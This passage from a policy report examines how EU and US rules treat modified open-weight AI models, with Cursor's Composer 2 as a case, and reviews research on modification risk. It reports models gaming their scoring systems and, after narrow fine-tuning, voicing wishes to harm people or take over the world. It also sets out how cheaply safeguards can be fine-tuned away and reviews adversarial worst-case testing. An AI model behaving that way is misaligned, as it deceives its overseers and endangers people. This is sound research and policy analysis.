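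The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent in the modifier's best judgement, provided the modifier writes down its assumptions. A modifier that used 40 per cent of the original compute could therefore honestly estimate 31 per cent, just under the threshold.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that sells a coding assistant, released Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was based on. A developer soon found an identifier containing the name Kimi in the assistant's network traffic. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and acknowledged that it should have said so at launch.

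Moonshot's licence lets people modify and sell the model. Its main condition is that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor's reported revenue was well above the revenue threshold. Moonshot said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company, so the two firms may have agreed on different terms. A census of Hugging Face would not have revealed the connection, because Cursor doesn't publish Composer 2's weights.

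Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the parent model. Cursor first trained it further on a large collection of data, most of it code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. On Cursor's own test of coding ability, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Cursor measured a rise from 47.3 to 61.7. Gains this large are reasonable evidence of a significant change in capability, at least in coding, regardless of how much compute Cursor used.

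Cursor also said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model. Cursor's modification used the other three-quarters, which is about three times the compute of the original training and about nine times the one-third threshold.

For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85 per cent. If the other 15 per cent is the original training of Kimi K2.5, the modification used 5.7 times the original compute, which is 17 times the threshold.

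### Estimating Composer 2's compute in FLOP

These ratios don't show the absolute amount of compute Cursor used, which matters for the 10²⁵ threshold. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token because it is a "mixture of experts" model. The Commission's April draft had the formula count only active parameters, and the final version limits the formula to some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Putting all 1.04 trillion parameters into the formula would overstate Kimi's compute by a factor of about 32.

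Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30.5 trillion tokens. People usually quote 15.5 trillion, but that figure covers only the earlier Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make K2.5. The table shows both versions because Cursor didn't explain which training it had included in the base model's quarter.

| Quantity | Counting K2's tokens only | Including K2.5's further training |
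|---|---|---|
| Tokens behind the base model | 15.5 trillion | 30.5 trillion |
| Original compute | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One-third threshold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's own compute for Composer 2 | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5, total | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

Under both estimates, Kimi K2.5 itself is below 10²⁵ and Composer 2 is above it. The lower estimate for Composer 2 is too close to the threshold to be decisive, because the total would be just under 10²⁵ if the base supplied 30 per cent of the compute instead of 25. The higher estimate is well above the threshold, and it is the better one if Cursor included everything that went into Kimi K2.5.

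The higher estimate is surprisingly large. Cursor's share of the compute would be enough to train the model on about 92 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used. Some of that compute probably went into generating the model's attempts at programming tasks rather than adjusting its weights. Cursor may also have measured compute in chip-hours or money, which don't convert precisely into FLOP.

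### Whether Cursor is legally a provider

The Commission defines training compute in two ways, so it matters how much of Cursor's compute went into generating attempts. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to changing the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. The guidelines don't specifically address attempts made during reinforcement learning, but these attempts look more like generated data than like changes to the weights. If they are treated as generated data, they would count towards the 10²⁵ threshold but perhaps not towards the one-third rule.

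Excluding the compute used to generate text probably wouldn't bring Cursor below the one-third threshold. Its reported compute is nine times the threshold, so eight-ninths of it would have to be excluded. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. If Cursor trained on every token the model generated, generation would be a quarter of the reinforcement-learning total. The share could be higher if Cursor discarded many attempts or counted chip-hours instead of operations, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train.

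Cursor would have a stronger case if it argued that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. The Commission says that a model is not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks competently, however much compute went into it. The April draft said this might exclude a model trained only on code, but the final version dropped that example. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised entirely in coding, but the model was built from a general-purpose one, and users also ask it to answer questions and write plans. A regulator would have to test how much general ability it retains.

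If Composer 2 is general-purpose and its total compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, Cursor could also face the heavier duties for systemic risk. The draft said explicitly that a modifier should add the original model's compute to its own when checking this threshold. The final version's section on modifiers omits that instruction and discusses only original models that already had systemic risk. But the annex counts the training behind any existing weights a model starts from as part of its cumulative compute, so the total is the same. Moonshot may never have had to assess Kimi K2.5 for systemic risk, so if Cursor didn't assess Composer 2, there may have been no systemic-risk assessment of either model under the Act.

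No regulator is known to have commented publicly on Composer 2's legal status. The duties applied when Cursor released the model, but they became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It may have contacted Cursor privately, decided that the model is too specialised to be covered, or not looked into the case. The lack of a public decision leaves a serious gap in the EU evidence on how a rule on modifiers works, because Composer 2 is the clearest known candidate for the rule.

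### Cheap changes that stay below the line

The one-third rule is a reasonable way to find well-funded modifiers. A company that can pay for a third of the original training can probably also afford to document what it did. Few companies will meet that threshold, and cloud providers and investors will know many of them.

A compute threshold is a bad way to find people who remove safeguards. Suppose a modifier trains a 70-billion-parameter model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 100 examples of 500 tokens each, repeated ten times. That is half a million tokens, or 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the modification uses one ten-millionth of the threshold amount. Lowering the threshold to 1 per cent of the original compute, or even a thousandth of 1 per cent, would cover many harmless modifiers but still not this one.

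In principle, the modifier could still be a provider, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough and the compute figure is only an indicator. But in its plain-language Q&A, the European Commission tells modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who relied on that answer would reasonably conclude that a change that uses little compute carries no duties. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could eventually give more weight to the change in risk than to the compute figure.

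Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) had doubts about using compute as a substitute for testing. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, which they wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, they treat compute as one of several proxies for how far a model's behaviour has changed. They point out that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on the modifier's aim. Efficient methods such as LoRA also make it hard to infer the size of a change from the compute used. For quantization, they think compute doesn't measure the change at all, and suggest using the loss of numerical precision instead.

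One proposal is to test the original and modified models on a broad set of tasks and compare their strengths and weaknesses. Another is to compare their answers question by question. This can reveal a change even when both models get the same overall score, because they may fail on different questions. Since testing every derivative would be expensive, researchers could apply each of the most popular modification methods at different strengths to several models and measure the results. If some easy-to-compute measure, such as the size of the changes to the weights, reliably predicted the change in behaviour, regulators could base a threshold on it.

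The Commission bases its one-third figure on an "expectation" that a model will change significantly at that level, not on an experiment of this kind. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't suggest a number. They regard the choice of threshold as a policy decision, and warn that the result of a comparison depends heavily on which tests a regulator chooses. For example, mathematics and history questions would show almost no difference after someone removed a model's safeguards.

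There is another gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If two companies each add 30 per cent of the original compute, neither passes the one-third threshold, though a single company that added the same 60 per cent would count as a provider. The Commission treats later training by the original provider as part of the same model, so that provider must keep its documentation up to date. But the Commission doesn't explain how to add up changes by unrelated modifiers.

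The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for changes below the threshold. This seems to leave the original provider responsible, even for a change that it didn't make and may not know about. Orrick argues that the Act's transparency rules lose some of their purpose if nobody updates the documentation, since fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks.

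### How American laws count fine-tuning

Williams and colleagues suggested a threshold of a tenth of the compute that brings an original model under the rules, which is a fixed amount, unlike the EU's one-third rule. If the rules begin at 10²³ FLOP, as they normally do for general-purpose models in the EU, modifiers would need to check their legal position after using 10²² FLOP. Composer 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Meditron would both exceed that threshold. If the rules began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP, but people who modified smaller models would have no duties.

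In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a fixed threshold for modifiers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have settled the question that Orrick finds open in EU law, but open-weight developers objected to being held responsible for strangers' changes.

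California's current law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no separate threshold for modifiers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train a frontier model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

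The wording doesn't make entirely clear whose compute counts. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total is above the 10²⁶ threshold, but the company itself has used only a fifth of the threshold amount. If another developer's compute counted, a student who spent a few minutes fine-tuning a model already above 10²⁶ could be a frontier developer too. It seems more likely that legislators meant to count only the compute a company uses itself, which would exclude nearly all modifiers.

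New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, with computing costs of more than $100 million. It had no separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it did cover a model made by distilling a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Covering distillation was sensible because it can transfer a great deal of ability for relatively little compute. But the duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company that distilled one would have had no duties under the act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

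The table shows how each rule would apply to Meditron's 70-billion-parameter version and to Composer 2, using the higher estimate for Composer 2. It assumes that both models are general-purpose and that their makers released them commercially while the rule was in force.

| Rule | Compute test for a modifier | Meditron | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | More than a third of the original compute | Not covered | Covered |
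| EU draft, April 2025 | More than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| Williams and colleagues' tenth, applied to the EU's 10²³ | More than 10²² FLOP | Passes the test | Passes the test |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵, on a model already covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Total above 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Total above 10²⁶, or distilled from a frontier model | Not covered | Not covered |

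A modification that exceeds the European threshold ninefold therefore doesn't meet the compute test in any of the three American texts. These were written to regulate the few companies with the most powerful models, and Composer 2's total is less than a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP. Cursor may soon close that gap. On the higher estimate, Composer 2.5 used 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, so a successor that used about two and a half times as much would reach California's threshold. Whether Cursor then became a frontier developer could depend on whether Moonshot's share of the compute counted.

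## Experiments on what modification does to risk

The amount of compute a modifier used shows how much training they did, but not how it changed the model. To find that out, researchers modify models and test the results. Their experiments give evidence about p in the earlier cost-benefit test, the chance that a modification is dangerous.

### How the experiments work

Researchers usually test a model, modify it and run the same tests again. As a control, they also modify another copy in a way that shouldn't add any special risk, for instance by training it on the same amount of harmless data.

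Some tests measure a model's willingness, for example by the share of dangerous requests it answers instead of refusing. Others measure its ability, for example by how well it finds mistakes in a laboratory procedure. A modification can change one without changing the other.

The choice of control affects what a result means. Suppose a model answers 5 per cent of dangerous requests before anyone modifies it, 9 per cent after fine-tuning on medical records, and 8 per cent after fine-tuning on the same amount of unrelated text. Fine-tuning on the records raised the rate by 4 percentage points, but their medical content explains only 1 of those points. A regulator needs the 4-point figure to judge whether fine-tuned models are less safe, and the 1-point figure to decide whether to treat medical data as a warning sign.

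Differences this small are hard to detect. With 720 answers from each model, the gap between 8 and 9 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data can also give different results, because the software presents the examples in a random order. Careful researchers therefore repeat both the fine-tuning and the testing.

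Researchers often have another AI model grade the answers, which adds errors. A badly fine-tuned model may also write nonsense, which the grader could mistake for a change in the model's values. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that addresses this problem by reporting ability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour.

### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

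The experiments mentioned earlier showed that deliberately removing a model's safeguards is cheap. Accidental weakening matters more when designing a duty for modifiers, because those who weaken safeguards by accident would probably comply with it.

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral after fine-tuning on ordinary data for mathematics, programming and sentiment analysis. More attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after this training, and the problem was worse when the data included some harmful examples.

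The average effect may be modest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses in dense models by 6.51 per cent. If that means percentage points, a modified model would answer about one more dangerous request in every fifteen. Mixture-of-experts models, which share Kimi K2.5's design, were less vulnerable, but the tests covered only small models.

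Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes several explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, so later training can easily disturb it. Another is that a model tends to revert towards the behaviour it learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training.

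Harmless training examples that weaken safeguards are hard to filter out, because filters look for harmful content. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore has to test the finished model, and so does a hospital or start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Some answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. They called this "emergent misalignment".

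The modified model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen before the experiment. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour, though it would still be alarming in a product.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how often the effect occurs in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, and repeated the whole experiment once. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. For a sentence about how the speaker would react to being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure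 code.

Only two of the 12 models were significantly worse than their controls in both runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 points lower in one run and 4.4 in the other, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three more showed the effect in only one run, and seven never showed it. Schreiber and Goldstein did reproduce the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own benchmark and 23.1 on a test of deception.

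Two in 12 is less reassuring than it sounds, because both affected models have more than 200 billion parameters and the best open-weight models are now even larger. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. But the evidence on size is limited. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters found that larger ones were, if anything, less affected, although that result could have been chance.

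Schreiber and Goldstein also subtract whatever damage the secure code did, to isolate the effect of the insecure code. So a model they classify as unaffected may still be less safe than it was before any fine-tuning.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* instead calls emergent misalignment robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and cites two other studies from 2025. The type of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code, but found a rate of about 42 per cent after training it on harmful medical advice. A model that doesn't show the effect with one kind of data may therefore still show it with another.

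Few modifiers would deliberately train a model on insecure code or harmful advice. The stated purpose of the training data also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. A firm that trains a model on clearly labelled security exercises probably faces much less risk than the headline result suggests.

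A more likely accident involves reinforcement learning. Taylor and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat its scoring system could become broadly misaligned even though its training data contained nothing harmful. Any company that trains a model with an automatic score could make this mistake. But the effect was weak or absent in the two Qwen models for which Schreiber and Goldstein cite results, so such accidents may be uncommon.

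Modifiers may be able to avoid the problem by stopping training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that models had usually learned the task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven affected runs, they could choose a copy that had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last safe copy had learned 75 and 87 per cent of the task. A duty to test several saved copies and keep a safe one might therefore be fairly easy to meet for people who train models on their own machines. Customers of a fine-tuning service may not have access to the intermediate copies.

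It may also become possible to detect or prevent the change inside the model. In the *Persona Subspace* experiments, fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects strengthened a shared pattern of internal activity already present in the original model. When the researchers blocked that pattern during training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Retraining a model afterwards to behave well may be less effective. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data cut an answer's misalignment score from 95 to 55. The model no longer invented a scene that wasn't in the picture, but it described the picture in stereotypes.

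### How much ability a modifier can add

Gains in ability are hard to compare across tests, since 10 more points in mathematics may be worth more or less than 10 more points in history. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert them all into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Williams and colleagues took the fivefold and twentyfold gains they cite from that paper.

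To calculate it, a researcher takes a model trained with an amount of compute C and measures its score with the improvement. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute that would have been needed to reach the same score without the improvement. The gain is

**Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times, although the fine-tuning took only about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the original training. The table gives some other estimates.

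| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
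| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The published results may also over-represent methods that worked well. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because most of these methods help with only some tasks.

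The gain can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes this point about methods used in original training, and treats the gain as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. A method might give a gain of a factor of 2 on a small model and 10 on a large one. A regulator who used a multiplier from experiments on small models could therefore badly underestimate the method's effect on a large one, or overestimate it if the gain shrinks with size.

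A newer estimate covers reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates that this training improves results on difficult mathematics and science tests as much as multiplying training compute by around 10. OpenAI's o1, for instance, scored as well on one science test as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the training compute. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute.

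The estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100. In those models, about half of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which costs more every time someone uses the model. Reasoning produced essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. Epoch AI calls its figures highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

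All of those models came from large companies improving their own work. An outside modifier may gain much less, because developers now apply many of these methods before they release a model. In 2023 a modifier could often start from a model that had never learned to use tools or reason step by step, but today's leading open-weight models can already do both.

Cursor's Composer 2 shows that large gains are still possible in a field such as coding, but Cursor used about three times the original model's compute to get them. The choice of original model also matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance people achieve after further training rises steadily with the compute used to train the original model.

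### Testing the worst case

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out how dangerous a hostile modifier could make the model. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

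They compared the modified model with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open-weight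 models but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

One of the biology results shows why tests of the released version aren't enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so a regulator who saw only that score would not have learned how much the model knew. The modified version scored higher than the human experts.

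Wallace and colleagues didn't give the open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what a modifier could do with those models. That strengthens the argument that gpt-oss added little, since its rivals might have matched it after similar training. But it also means the study doesn't show how dangerous open-weight models in general could become.

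The worst case for gpt-oss itself may also be worse than the one OpenAI found. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and they warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could together reach a dangerous level. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though it sought outside feedback and published an outline of its method.

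The hacking results are already out of date as a guide to open-weight models. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

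Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so a modifier would have had little to remove. The simulated network also had no defenders or security alarms, so it was easier to attack successfully than a well-protected company would be.

The two institutes don't report fine-tuning Kimi K3 for hacking, so their results show what people can do with the model as released. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, has the same limitation. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without any special effort to improve their performance, and says this probably led it to underestimate them slightly. A regulator can read these scores as a minimum for what a skilled modifier might achieve. The OpenAI study suggests that modification may add little to a model's hacking ability and more to its biology ability, but this is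 one result from one model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

An original developer can try to limit the worst case by leaving dangerous material out of the pre-training data. Most other safeguards suppress knowledge that the model still has, and a modifier can often restore it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to corrupt, and is the source of the tenfold gain in resistance that the *Singapore Consensus* cites.

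Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of them, automatic filters first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about these threats but about as well on everything else. A more selective version of the filter added less than 1 per cent to the compute used in training.

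O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology through fine-tuning. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. Fine-tuning on ordinary text about other subjects can also undo safeguards by accident. It quickly undid one of the later safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

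These attacks were small compared with what a determined modifier could afford. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05 per cent of the original training text. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The adversary OpenAI imagined could spend ten thousand times as much.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt. Another safeguard, added after training, largely prevented this. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned a model and gave it the information. They note that someone who can find this information may have little need for the model.

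OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected this to make the model worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction, but it did not. Half the material may still be enough for a large model to learn from, or the tests may depend on general scientific ability, which nobody wants to filter out.

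The models in *Deep Ignorance* are also far smaller than the leading ones, and the tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to create one. Filtering is a promising way to slow down harmful modification in biology, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it would work on a model with a trillion parameters. Filtering also can't help with models that developers have already released.

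### What modifiers can start from

Modifiers outside the big companies can freely change only the models that others release, so their starting point depends largely on the best open-weight model. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), that model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured the gap by finding the day a closed model first matched the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index of general ability, which was 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

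The lag depends on both the models and the date it is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months over the first months of 2026.

Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in general ability. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. The models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test later that month in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

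These gaps correspond to NTIA's "policymaking runway" and give regulators a rough forecast that, in three to seven months, modifiers may be able to start from models as capable as today's closed ones. Modifiers could reach that level sooner on a specialised task, because a well-funded modifier can push a model beyond its original level, or later if developers decide to keep their best models closed.

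### From the laboratory to real modifiers

Experiments measure the effect of a particular change, but to estimate p, a regulator also needs to know what share of modifiers make that change. Suppose a certain kind of fine-tuning weakens the safeguards of half the models that researchers try it on. If one modifier in five uses it, it will have weakened the safeguards of a tenth of all modified models, but if one in 500 uses it, the share is one in a thousand.

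The models and methods in these studies aren't a random sample of those people use. Researchers tend to choose data that might cause trouble, and many use models small enough for a university to afford. The fine-tuning studies also provide little evidence about quantized models, which make up a large share of the derivatives on Hugging Face, so even a good estimate of how often fine-tuning weakens safeguards would apply to only some modifiers.

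A weakened model causes harm only if someone asks it for something dangerous, gets a useful answer and acts on it, and other safeguards may still stop them. A hospital's fine-tuned model that refuses fewer requests for help with weapons may be used only by doctors, but anyone could use the same model if it were on a public hub.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that little tracking exists to reveal a problem in advance. Laboratory tests can't replace this tracking, since they show only what a modified model could do if someone misused it.

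## Harm traced to modified models

In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found very few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm. They cited news reports of fake pornography of British celebrities and a smear campaign against a British politician, but could say only that modified models had plausibly made some of this material.

Their finding no longer holds for image models. Researchers have since counted tens of thousands of published variants made to depict real people, and analysts have found models that offenders trained on pictures of known victims of child abuse. Even so, investigators can seldom link a particular image to a particular model. The finding mostly still holds for language models. People publish thousands of versions with weakened safeguards, and criminals sell access to some, but there is little public evidence of specific harm that wouldn't have happened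 without the modification.

### What an investigator has to prove

To blame a modification for a harm, an investigator has to show that the harm occurred, that someone used an AI model to cause it, that the model had been modified, and that the modification made a difference.

| What must be proved | Evidence that could prove it | Why it is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| The harm occurred | A victim's report, an image, a financial loss | Victims may not know, or may not report it |
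| Someone used an AI model | Visible errors, a confession, files on a seized computer | Good fakes look real, and text seldom carries any trace |
| The model was a modified one | The model's files, metadata in an image, a company's logs | People who run models at home leave no logs with a company |
| The modification made a difference | A test of the original model on the same task | Investigators rarely have the exact model and prompts |

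Some cases drop out at each step of tracing harm to a modified model. Suppose, using invented figures, that modified models contribute to 1,000 harmful incidents in a year. Victims report 500 of them, and investigators recognise the use of AI in 300 of those reports. They identify the modified model in 30 of these cases and can show that the modification mattered in ten. A serious problem could therefore leave very few proven examples.

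The available evidence tends to cover either modified models or the harm, but not the link between them. Studies of model hubs can identify modified models but can't show what people do with them, while hotlines and police who receive a harmful image often can't find out which model produced it.

### Image models made to depict real people

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Hugging Face and a hub that specialises in image models for variants that generate pictures of identifiable people. The specialised hub let uploaders tag a model "Celebrity". The researchers checked that this tag almost always marked photorealistic models of real people, then collected the record of every model that carried it. They found 34,439 such models, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA adapters.

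To see who the models depicted, the researchers hand-labelled a smaller set of 15,349 models from both hubs. They chose models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, two families of open-weight image models, and left out rarely downloaded models and plain copies. About 2,080 were made to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Only 197 were on Hugging Face. Flux came out in August 2024, and by that December 44 per cent of the new Flux adapters on the specialised hub were of real people.

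Most of the popular models depicted actresses and musicians, but some of the women were barely public figures. More than 1,000 of the models tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged for Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

An adapter named after a person is good evidence that someone modified a model and of what they wanted it to do. How much the adapter improves the likeness depends on the person. A general image model may already produce a fair likeness of a film star, because her pictures are all over the internet. It is very unlikely to produce one of someone with a few thousand followers, so her likeness would come almost entirely from the adapter.

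The study can't show how much harm followed. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and the hubs have no record of what people made with the downloaded files. None of the model descriptions they examined mentioned the consent of the person depicted. About 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2 per cent "nude", but the hub banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

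The study misses models that people share privately and models whose uploaders didn't use the tag, which makes the problem look smaller. Its counts can also make the problem look larger, because one person may be the subject of many models and the same user may download a file several times.

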